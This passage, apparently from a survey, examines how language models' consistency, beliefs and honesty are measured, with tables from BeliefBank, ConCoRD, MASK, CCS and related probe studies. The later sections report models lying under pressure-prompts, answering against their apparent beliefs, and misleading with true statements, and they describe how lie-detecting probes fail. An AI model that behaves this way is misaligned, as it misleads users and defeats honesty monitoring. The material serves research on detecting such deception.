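The solver therefore correctly concludes that a pine is not a vertebrate, using only Macaw's answers and the rules.

Kassner and colleagues also tried putting three of Macaw's earlier answers about the same animal or plant into the prompt. The table shows the results after all the questions had been asked. "Rules obeyed" is the share of rules whose conclusion held, out of those whose condition the system accepted.

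| Method | F1 | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Random earlier answers in the prompt | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Most relevant earlier answers in the prompt | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |

The random earlier answers raised F1 by more than 8 points without making the system more consistent. The solver improved both F1 and consistency, but both gains are less impressive than they look. Kassner and colleagues measured consistency with the same rules the solver used, so a high score was almost guaranteed. They had also derived most of the dataset's labels from those rules, so making answers obey the rules tends to bring them closer to the labels.

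The solver sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Together, these two answers outweighed the first, and the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true. The cause was probably reversed rules such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or...". Kassner and colleagues included these rules to discourage the trivial solution of marking every statement false, which would satisfy every ordinary implication.

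### Estimating the rules with a second model

Writing rules by hand is impractical for most subjects, so Mitchell, Noh and colleagues used a second model to estimate them in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022). This model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their system, ConCoRD, then uses a solver to combine these judgements with the first model's answers.

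In simplified form, the solver scores each combination of truth values by starting at 1 and multiplying by $p/(1-p)$ for each statement marked true, where $p$ is the first model's probability that the statement is true. For each rule the combination breaks, the solver also multiplies by 1 minus the second model's confidence in that rule. Suppose the first model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.4 to "a sparrow has feet", and the second model gives 95% confidence to the rule that the first statement implies the second.

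| Sparrow is a bird | Sparrow has feet | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 9 × 0.67 | 6.0 |
| true | false | 9 × 0.05 | 0.45 |
| false | true | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| false | false | 1 | 1.0 |

The first row has the highest score, so ConCoRD changes the answer about feet to "true". Two settings control how much weight the second model gets and how confident it must be for the solver to use a rule. Mitchell and colleagues chose these settings using 1,072 labelled facts, so the method needs some recorded answers.

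They compared ConCoRD with a solver that used BeliefBank's own rules.

| Model | Method | F1 | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | no solver | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Macaw-Large | ConCoRD | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-Large | BeliefBank's rules | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Macaw-3B | no solver | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Macaw-3B | ConCoRD | 0.931 | 0.947 |
| Macaw-3B | BeliefBank's rules | 0.905 | 0.936 |

For Macaw-Large, BeliefBank's rules led to fewer contradictions than the estimated rules but also to a lower F1. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that filtering out uncertain rules may work better than strictly following a fixed list. ConCoRD did not have the rules used to create the labels, so its gains are more convincing evidence than the original solver's that removing contradictions can improve accuracy.

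Which rules help depends on the model. With contradictions alone, ConCoRD's F1 was 0.892 for Macaw-Large and 0.865 for Macaw-3B. With implications alone, it was 0.827 for Macaw-Large and 0.917 for Macaw-3B. Implications alone did not help Macaw-Large, the smaller model.

### Training a model on the rules

A solver has to run every time someone asks a new set of questions. Calanzone and colleagues instead train the model itself, using a quantity called the semantic loss, which is small when the model is likely to obey a rule. To derive it for one implication, let $p_1$ be the model's probability that an albatross is a bird and $p_2$ its probability that an albatross is an animal. If we treat the two as independent, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

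| Bird | Animal | Probability | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $p_1 p_2$ | yes |
| true | false | $p_1(1-p_2)$ | no |
| false | true | $(1-p_1)p_2$ | yes |
| false | false | $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ | yes |

The three combinations that obey the rule have a total probability of $1 - p_1(1-p_2)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this total:

$$L = -\ln\bigl(1 - p_1(1-p_2)\bigr)$$

The probabilities in the earlier example, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, give a total of 0.64 and a loss of 0.45. Training can reduce the loss to about 0.05 by raising $p_2$ to 0.95. Lowering $p_1$ to 0.1 reduces the loss about as much, but the model then answers "false" when asked whether an albatross is a bird.

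Calanzone and colleagues close this loophole with a factual version of the rule, which takes the truth of the first statement from the knowledge base. If the first statement is true, only the first row of the table is allowed, and the loss becomes

$$L = -\ln(p_1 p_2) = -\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss for training a model on two statements labelled true. The rule supplies the label for the second statement.

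The table for a rule doubles in size with each added statement. Calanzone and colleagues avoid listing every row by converting each rule into a compact network of additions and multiplications. Converting a rule and calculating its loss together take about 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers acknowledge that treating the statements as independent can bias what the model learns.

They trained LLaMA-2 7B on facts about seven subjects, including albatrosses, daffodils and computers. The table shows the model's scores on the test facts, averaged over four pairs of label words. "Implication" takes the truth of the first statement from the knowledge base, while "implication, own answers" takes it from the model's answer.

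| Training | Factuality (F1) | Implication | Negation | Implication, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Labelled facts only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Factual implications | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All rules together | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The paper's text does not always match this table. The text reports that training on the negation rule improved factuality by 19%, but the table shows a fall from 0.27 to 0.22. The text also reports no harm to the model's general fluency, but the table shows that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62 after training on all the rules. Training on labelled facts alone raised it to 117.

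The negation score of 0.48 is an average of very different results for four pairs of label words. After training on the negation rule, the model scored 0.92 with "true" and "false" and 1.00 with "yes" and "no", but close to zero with the other two pairs. Training probably used only the first two pairs.

A model could get even the perfect score without knowledge. The model's other scores with "yes" and "no" fit a strategy of accepting every statement without a "not" and rejecting every statement with one. Its F1 was 0.44, which a model that accepts everything would get if about 28% of the statements were true. The test facts must therefore have included a larger share of true statements than BeliefBank as a whole, where about 10% are true. Even the untrained LLaMA-2 70B did poorly, since its F1 of 0.47 is barely higher than the 0.44 it would have got by accepting everything.

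### Why factuality can be 0.98 and negation 0.01

After training on factual implications, LLaMA-2 7B had almost perfect factuality but contradicted itself on 99% of the negation pairs. Both scores are possible because the factuality test includes only affirmative statements, such as "an albatross is a bird". A model that ignores the word "not" can get all of these right:

| Statement | Correct answer | Model's answer | Counts towards factuality |
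|---|---|---|---|
| An albatross is a bird | true | true | yes |
| An albatross is not a bird | false | true | no |
| An albatross is a fish | false | false | yes |
| An albatross is not a fish | true | false | no |

This model matches every recorded value in the factuality test and gets every negation wrong. The proof that a model with no factual errors has no contradictions applies only if the negations also count as facts. With a negation score of 0.01, the model was right on at most about 50.5% of the statements and negations together.

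The training did not improve the negation score because the factual implication rule does not include negations. Cheng and colleagues point out that, in general, improving one type of logical consistency does not necessarily improve the others. When Calanzone and colleagues trained on all the rules together, the negation score rose to 0.82, but factuality was 0.75 instead of 0.98. The combined training is the better choice if users will ask questions containing "not".

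A model can also get a perfect implication score by accepting every statement. Calanzone and colleagues tested the trained models on the true science statements they had used to compare label words. These statements come from a collection called EntailmentBank and are linked by implications. The model trained on factual implications satisfied 98% of them, while the untrained model satisfied between 59% and 87%, depending on how many steps the chains of implications had. But with "yes" and "no" as label words, the trained model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and never answered "no". The results are therefore weak evidence that the training carries over to new subjects.

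### A model that rejects almost everything

Calanzone and colleagues also trained Macaw-Large. They trained one version in the usual way on labelled facts, without rules. Its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.03, but its implication score fell only from 0.83 to 0.72, so a model can fail and still have a fairly high implication score.

About 90% of the facts are false, and the model had learned to answer "false" to almost everything. That ruins F1, which depends on accepting true statements. It has much less effect on the implication score:

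$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{rules with an accepted condition and a broken conclusion}}{\text{rules with an accepted condition}}$$

A model that rejects "an albatross is a bird" can't break any rule that begins "if an albatross is a bird", so the score excludes those rules. Suppose there are 1,000 rules and the model accepts the condition of only 25. If it breaks 7 of these, its score is 0.72, although the other 975 rules weren't tested. Some of the 25 are also easy to obey because their conclusions are negative. For example, a model that rejects nearly everything will obey "if an albatross is a bird, it is not a fish".

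A model that accepts nothing has no score, because the formula divides zero by zero. A tester has to decide whether to call that perfect consistency, complete inconsistency or neither. Reporting the number of rules that applied would make such cases easy to spot.

When Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on the rules as well as the facts, its F1 was 0.96 and its implication score was 0.99. This comparison favours training with rules, because the rules supply labels for statements missing from the other version's training data. A fairer comparison would have worked out those labels in advance and trained the other version on them too. The advantage disappeared when more labelled facts were available. With 75% of the facts, ordinary training reached an F1 of 0.97 and an implication score of 0.98, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for training with rules.

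### When the prompt contains the facts

Ghosh and colleagues define logical consistency with only two truth values, so an answer $\mathrm{LLM}(q)$ is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). A model is consistent if

$$\mathrm{LLM}(\neg q) = \neg\,\mathrm{LLM}(q)$$

$$\mathrm{LLM}(p \vee q) = \mathrm{LLM}(p) \vee \mathrm{LLM}(q)$$

$$\mathrm{LLM}(p \wedge q) = \mathrm{LLM}(p) \wedge \mathrm{LLM}(q)$$

A model that accepts p and q separately but rejects "p and q" breaks the third condition. This scheme does not allow undetermined answers.

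The facts came from Freebase, Wikidata and NELL, a knowledge base that a program built by reading the web. For each question, the researchers put about 1,000 tokens of related triples into the prompt. These normally included a true fact the model could look up, so the experiment tested reading more than stored knowledge. On simple facts from Freebase, adding the triples raised LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 51% to 88%, and the share of pairs to which it gave opposite answers from 3% to 77%.

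Ghosh and colleagues then trained three small models on 4,000 examples from Freebase. Average consistency rose by 14 percentage points, from 0.74 to 0.88 (they report this as 14%). Average accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.88. The models also improved on facts from the other two knowledge bases, which were not used in training.

The researchers "negated" simple facts in this experiment by swapping in a different object, which does not produce a real negation. For "the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", they replaced Hanoi with Sorkh Qaleh, a place in Iran. A model that thinks the capital is Ho Chi Minh City would reject both statements. It would be wrong about Hanoi without contradicting itself, but would be counted as inconsistent in the test. As with other swapped statements, both versions can also be true, for example when the objects are films honoured by the Golden Globe for best director.

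These pairs therefore measure something close to accuracy. Each pair contains one true and one false statement, so we can again calculate how often a model got both wrong. The table shows this rate for three models before training, along with the result for the real negations from FEVER.

| Model and source | Type of negation | Accuracy | Opposite answers | Both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
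| LLaMA-2 13B, Freebase | swapped object | 90% | 81% | about 1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, NELL | swapped object | 71% | 44% | about 1% |
| Gemma-2B, Wikidata | swapped object | 76% | 52% | about 0% |
| Gemma-2B, FEVER | real negation | 73% | 95% | about 25% |

With swapped objects, the models almost never got both answers wrong, so their accuracy practically determined their consistency ($c \approx 2a - 1$). For example, an accuracy of 76% implies a consistency of about 52%. The gains in accuracy and consistency on simple facts after training are therefore one result reported in two ways. With real negations, accuracy and consistency can differ widely.

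On statements with "or", accuracy and consistency sometimes moved in opposite directions. On NELL, training raised Gemma-2B's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.88 but lowered its consistency from 0.98 to 0.87. Before training, the model probably accepted nearly every statement. Accepting every statement is perfectly consistent for "or" and correct for three of the four combinations of truth values.

Larger models did not need the training. When the prompt told LLaMA-2 70B to answer "yes" if the fact was in the supplied triples and "no" otherwise, its consistency on simple facts rose from 0.53 to 0.99. GPT-4o's consistency rose from 0.91 to 0.98. But on chains of two facts, GPT-4o was far more accurate than LLaMA-2 13B (94% against 68%) and less consistent (64% against 73%).

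### Reworded logic questions for GPT-5.4

For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and reworded each in four ways, for example by adding a double negation or by turning "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Most of the questions state their own premises, so they test reasoning rather than stored facts. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

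| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the last column "family consistency", but it is a strict form of accuracy, since a model that gave wrong but compatible answers to all five versions of a question would fail. In practice, most of the failures must be real inconsistencies. GPT-5.4-mini got the original question right in 98.9% of the families and all five versions right in 60.3%, so in 38.6% it got the original right and at least one reworded version wrong.

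Changing the sentence to the passive voice caused few errors. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the passive version right 98.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the "if not" versions. Negation seems to cause more errors than unfamiliar wording does.

Fifty of the families are closer to a test of stored facts, because they put several negations around common knowledge such as "cats are mammals". GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in only half of these families without reasoning and in 94% with high reasoning effort. The model almost certainly had these facts stored in both cases, so its errors came from interpreting the negations.

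High reasoning effort did not raise GPT-5.4's overall score because the model did worse on questions about "all" and "some". On these, the share of families with five right answers fell from 92% to 20%. The model answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, and Gu and Chen counted all these answers as wrong.

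## What yes-or-no answers show about a model's beliefs

Calanzone and colleagues describe a language model as a collection of beliefs about facts, and they infer each belief from one answer, such as "yes" to the question about the albatross. In the BeliefBank paper, Kassner and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a system appears to believe a statement if its answers fit that statement and its other beliefs. For example, a system that believes eagles are birds should answer "yes" to "Is an eagle a type of bird?" It should also answer correctly about what follows, such as whether eagles lay eggs, as far as its other knowledge and reasoning ability allow.

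One answer is weak evidence of a belief in this stricter sense. When Kassner and colleagues asked their model whether swallows have gills, it answered "yes". When they put the model's earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish before the same question, it answered "no". Two testers who each saw a different one of these replies would reach opposite conclusions about what the model believes.

### The fact, the belief and the answer

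If a model has a belief about a statement, that belief can differ from both the recorded truth value and the model's answer. The table shows the four possible patterns for the true statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

| Pattern | Recorded value | Belief | Answer | Factually consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sincere | true | true | true | yes |
| Honest error | true | false | false | no |
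| Answer against belief | true | true | false | no |
| Right by luck | true | false | true | yes |

Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. If it answers "no" because it has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital, it makes an honest error. If it believes the capital is Canberra but answers "no" because the prompt tells it to play someone who is bad at geography, it answers against its belief. If it believes the capital is Sydney but answers "yes" because it tends to say "yes" to everything, it is right by luck. A factual consistency score can't distinguish luck from knowledge, or an honest error from an answer against belief.

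Two very different models can therefore get the same score. Let $a$ be the share of statements on which a model's belief is right, and $h$ the share of its answers that agree with its belief. If the two are independent, the model matches the knowledge base on a share of

$$ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

A model with $a = 0.90$ and $h = 0.80$ scores 0.74, the same as a model with $a = 0.74$ that always answers as it believes. Teaching the first model more facts could raise its score to 0.80 at most, because it would still answer contrary to its beliefs 20% of the time.

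The table also leaves out models that have no belief about a statement and simply guess.

### Answers under pressure

To tell these cases apart, a tester has to measure the belief separately from the answer. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this by asking about the same fact in two settings. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples goes through these steps:

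1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for example while it writes a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, two more questions approach it indirectly.
3. A second language model converts each reply into a value for one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers, which measures honesty, and the neutral answers with the true value, which measures accuracy.

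If the neutral answers disagree with each other, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief. This is close to the BeliefBank account, since a belief requires consistent answers to repeated and related questions.

The researchers tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Among the ten with exact rates listed, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of the examples, although the most capable ones answered neutral questions accurately over 70% of the time. These rates do not describe current models, but they show that a good score on neutral questions is a poor guide to what a model will say when it has a reason to say something else.

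Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation. A model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often, which gives them more chances to lie. Some of their analyses leave out examples where the model has no consistent belief, which is the fairer comparison. Evasive replies don't count as lies either, so a model that always evaded the question would get a perfect honesty score.

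In this test, a "belief" can be either something the model already held or something it has just read in the prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure prompt in MASK, one of which gives the model the facts and then encourages it to give a false account of them. A knowledge base would not help in checking a belief that comes from the prompt.

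MASK also depends on the neutral answers being sincere. If training had taught a model to give the same false answer whenever someone asked about a certain subject, MASK would record the falsehood as the model's belief and count the model as honest. Ren and colleagues checked their verdicts by asking GPT-4o about its earlier replies after removing the pressure to lie. Its reports agreed with the verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the verdicts, but the reports come from the same model and could also be false.

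### Contrast-Consistent Search

Another approach examines the model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the numbers that a network computes between reading a text and predicting the next token. A probe is a small separate program that learns to detect some property of the text from these numbers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known probe for truth. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), needs neither correct answers nor the model's own replies.

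CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It runs the model on both texts and collects the activations. To remove the most obvious difference within a pair, the final "Yes" or "No", CCS subtracts from each text's activations the average for all texts with the same ending. The probe then multiplies the resulting numbers by a set of weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability $p$ that the text is true.

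The weights come from minimising the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is a version of negation consistency in which the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second term pushes one of them towards 0. The table shows why CCS needs both terms.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
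|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could get a perfect result by returning 0.5 for everything if there were no confidence term, or 0 for everything if there were no consistency term. To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which gives 0.85 in the second row.

The loss does not determine which side is "true", because swapping the two labels throughout leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both labellings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

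"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that reads answers from a model's internal activations without using labels, on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the data, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one label. A probe trained with correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as the models' own answers.

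Burns and colleagues tested models with a misleading prompt, which put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to invite the model to continue the pattern. The prompt did not mislead most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what we would expect if UnifiedQA kept its beliefs and answered against them. However, the result comes from one model, and many of the ten datasets ask about the mood of a review, the topic of a text or the end of a story rather than about stored facts.

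### What else a probe might find

A probe that does well on true and false statements may have found something that only correlates with truth in the test data. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss cannot rule this out. Suppose $h$ is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and a probe returns $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two probabilities are always 1 and 0, in some order, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe that detects even numbers of letters therefore does as well on this loss as one that detects truth. Similarly, a model's yes-or-no answers can obey the negation rule and all be wrong.

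The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that CCS finds them in practice. To test that, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to movie reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When each prompt ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the accuracy of CCS and two similar methods dropped to 50%. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

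In a more realistic version, the prompt stated an opinion, again chosen at random, held by a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. A third experiment asked for the topic of a text. In the sample questions, Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics.

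The problem with Alice matters more than the one with "Banana", because a test designer can remove random words but not characters. Keeping track of what different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each person's beliefs are roughly consistent, so a probe that looks for consistency could find any of them. But Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for the second experiment: the probe detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

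A probe trained with the correct answers as labels worked well in every experiment. The activations therefore still contained the right answer, and the methods that used no labels had picked out something more prominent.

Training with labels has its own weakness. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probe using Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested it at three layers of the network on sentences with "not". About half of these sentences were true.

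| Test | Science facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on other negations | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated science facts right, and one that guessed at random would get 50%. The real probe scored between the two, so it partly ignored the negation. LLaMA-2 7B also partly ignored negation in its answers after training on factual implications.

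More varied training data would help with negated statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can solve the general problem. Labelled training needs statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and among such statements, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and widely accepted. Adding common misconceptions would separate truth from wide acceptance, but it still wouldn't isolate the model's belief, because the model may believe the misconceptions too.

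### Improved probes and a third class

Several later studies propose fixes for these faults. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the distractions. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts, which is "Yes" versus "No", but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge. The method therefore sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. This should reduce the distraction from "Banana" and "Shed", but it does not distinguish a model's beliefs from a character's.

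*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) examines how the text before a sentence affects a probe's classification of it, and concludes that the directions these probes use are sensitive to context. Probes trained on lists of true and false statements often fail to catch errors in a model's own replies. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests this may be because the probes track what the model believes at that moment rather than what is true. As evidence, it reports that the probe's signal predicts whether a model will retract a wrong answer. A belief probe should predict this, because a model that believes its wrong answer has no reason to retract it.

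The most thorough attempt is by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They criticise earlier probes for forcing every statement into "true" or "false", for treating a dataset's labels as if they were the model's knowledge, and for using only the last token. Their probe, sAwMIL, has a third class, "neither", for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts, which corresponds to the undetermined answers in a true-or-false test. The probe also uses every token and learns which ones matter. For example, "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false until the word "Latvia".

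One study tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on 22,655 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. About half of the statements contain "not". Besides true and false statements, the study included a third class with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

The earlier two-class probes often labelled these invented statements true or false with high confidence, and they did worse on subjects outside their training data. In some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. When asked directly, the models overused one answer, which for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct was "false". The new probe did better than both methods and carried over better to new subjects.

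Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted the models' activations along each probe's direction for "true" and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct next words compared with random ones. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for a 2024 probe by Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for the simplest probe, which uses the difference between the average true and false activations. The models therefore make some use of what these probes detect.

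Their claim that models do not store truth and falsehood as opposites is less well supported. They compare the direction for "true" with the direction for "false" and report an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 means the two directions lie on one line and 2 means they are at right angles. But each direction separates one class of statements (true, false or neither) from both of the others. Suppose the three classes form clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. True and false are then at opposite ends of one side, but the two directions meet at 120 degrees, which by the usual formula gives an effective rank of 1.93. The result is good evidence of a third signal, but it is also consistent with a single axis from false to true.

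The third signal may also track something narrower than a lack of belief. Every "neither" statement contains made-up names, so the probe could have learned to detect unfamiliar words. A better test would use real but obscure towns. The probe is also guaranteed to return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, but "right" means the label in the dataset. If the model believes something false, the guarantee covers the true label rather than the one that matches the model's belief, so the paper's own second criticism still partly applies to its probe.

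### Hidden knowledge

A model's activations may contain facts that it does not state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect candidate answers and define the model's knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

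The score can be external, computed from the model's token probabilities, or internal, computed by a probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external score.

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions made from Wikidata triples, covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, used another model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher $K$ than any outside score for every model and every type of fact, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but 14% for Llama-3-8B.

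In one example, Gemma-2-9B was asked to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The outside score in the table is P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when it judges a proposed answer.

| Candidate | Correct | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.980 | 0.065 |
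| BMW | no | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the others, so its $K$ is 1. P(True) ranks only five of the eight pairs correctly. But the two do equally well as true-or-false tests with a cut-off of 0.5. P(True) accepts both correct answers and two incorrect ones, while the probe rejects all six, so each gets four out of six right. Factual consistency measures only how well a method judges whether a given answer is true, not how well it identifies the best answer.

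For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first once the researchers had added it to the sampled answers.

A yes-or-no question supplies the object, so it can reveal some knowledge that a model doesn't produce when asked an open question. Among scores based on the model's output probabilities, P(True), the probability the model assigns to a given answer being true, performed best in every comparison. It did much better than the probability of generating the answer. A mismatch with the knowledge base is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance on an open question than on a yes-or-no question.

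The 40% figure probably overstates how much knowledge is hidden. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions about the same four relations, while the outside scores involved no training. Training the model to judge answers might close part of the gap. They also used only one wording per question and left out larger models because they were too expensive.

### Probes as lie detectors

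If a probe could read beliefs reliably, a tester could detect lies by comparing the probe's output with the model's answers. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that probes for truth and lies often fail when a model plays a character who denies the facts, and that they pick up features that only happen to accompany lying. CCS had the same problem in 2023 when prompts included the opinion of a character named Alice.

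Berger (2026) points out in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that deception does not require a false statement. For example, someone who has not finished a report can mislead by truthfully saying, "I worked on it all weekend." Some of the three open models tested reliably misled their audience with statements that were not false. Neither a probe for falsehood nor a comparison with a knowledge base would detect this kind of deception.

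Another difficulty in evaluating these detectors is that researchers need examples that are certainly lies. To identify these, they must already know what the model believed, which is what the detector is meant to reveal.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, their second paper on what a probe should look for, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief. Each requirement can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

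Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about facts the model should know from its training. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Disputed claims, such as whether humans have free will, can't be used to test for it.

Coherence means that the representation gives logically consistent values to rephrased, negated and combined statements. If a model believes that Paris is in France and believes that Proust was a French author, the same probe should find that it believes the two statements joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without an answer key. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

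Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works for cities, plants and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a practical requirement, because a probe that works only on subjects with known answers can't reveal beliefs about anything else. They note some evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

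Use means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. To test this, a researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes to match. Suppose we push the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If its answer changes from an umbrella to a newspaper, it was using the belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's shifts are a limited test of this kind because they changed how the model completed the statement itself, not a decision that depends on it.

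Murray Shanahan and others argue, as Herrmann and Levinstein report, that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but we still track the truth in many areas because doing so helps us reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because that improves its predictions. This reply shows that a language model could have beliefs, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model does.

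A milder sceptical view is that "belief" is only a convenient description of a pattern in a model's answers. Two of the definitions above are compatible with this view. Kassner and colleagues write that a system "appears" to believe something, and Ren and colleagues define a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. On this view, a model that answers against its belief is only answering differently in two settings. Herrmann and Levinstein think there is a further fact to discover inside the model. They accept that the search may fail, in which case they would see little use in talking about beliefs.

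Some researchers examine a model's internals partly because they consider its behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024 because models carry out long tasks with software tools, so an observer can also compare their answers with their actions.

### Which standards factual consistency can test

All four standards apply to a representation inside the model, while factual consistency applies to the model's answers. The table shows how much a true-or-false test can establish.

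| Standard | What true-or-false answers can test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answers are right, if the test keeps to facts the model should know |
| Coherence | Nothing from single facts; paraphrases, negations and implications can test the answers |
| Uniformity | Whether scores differ between subjects, but not whether the model represents them in the same way |
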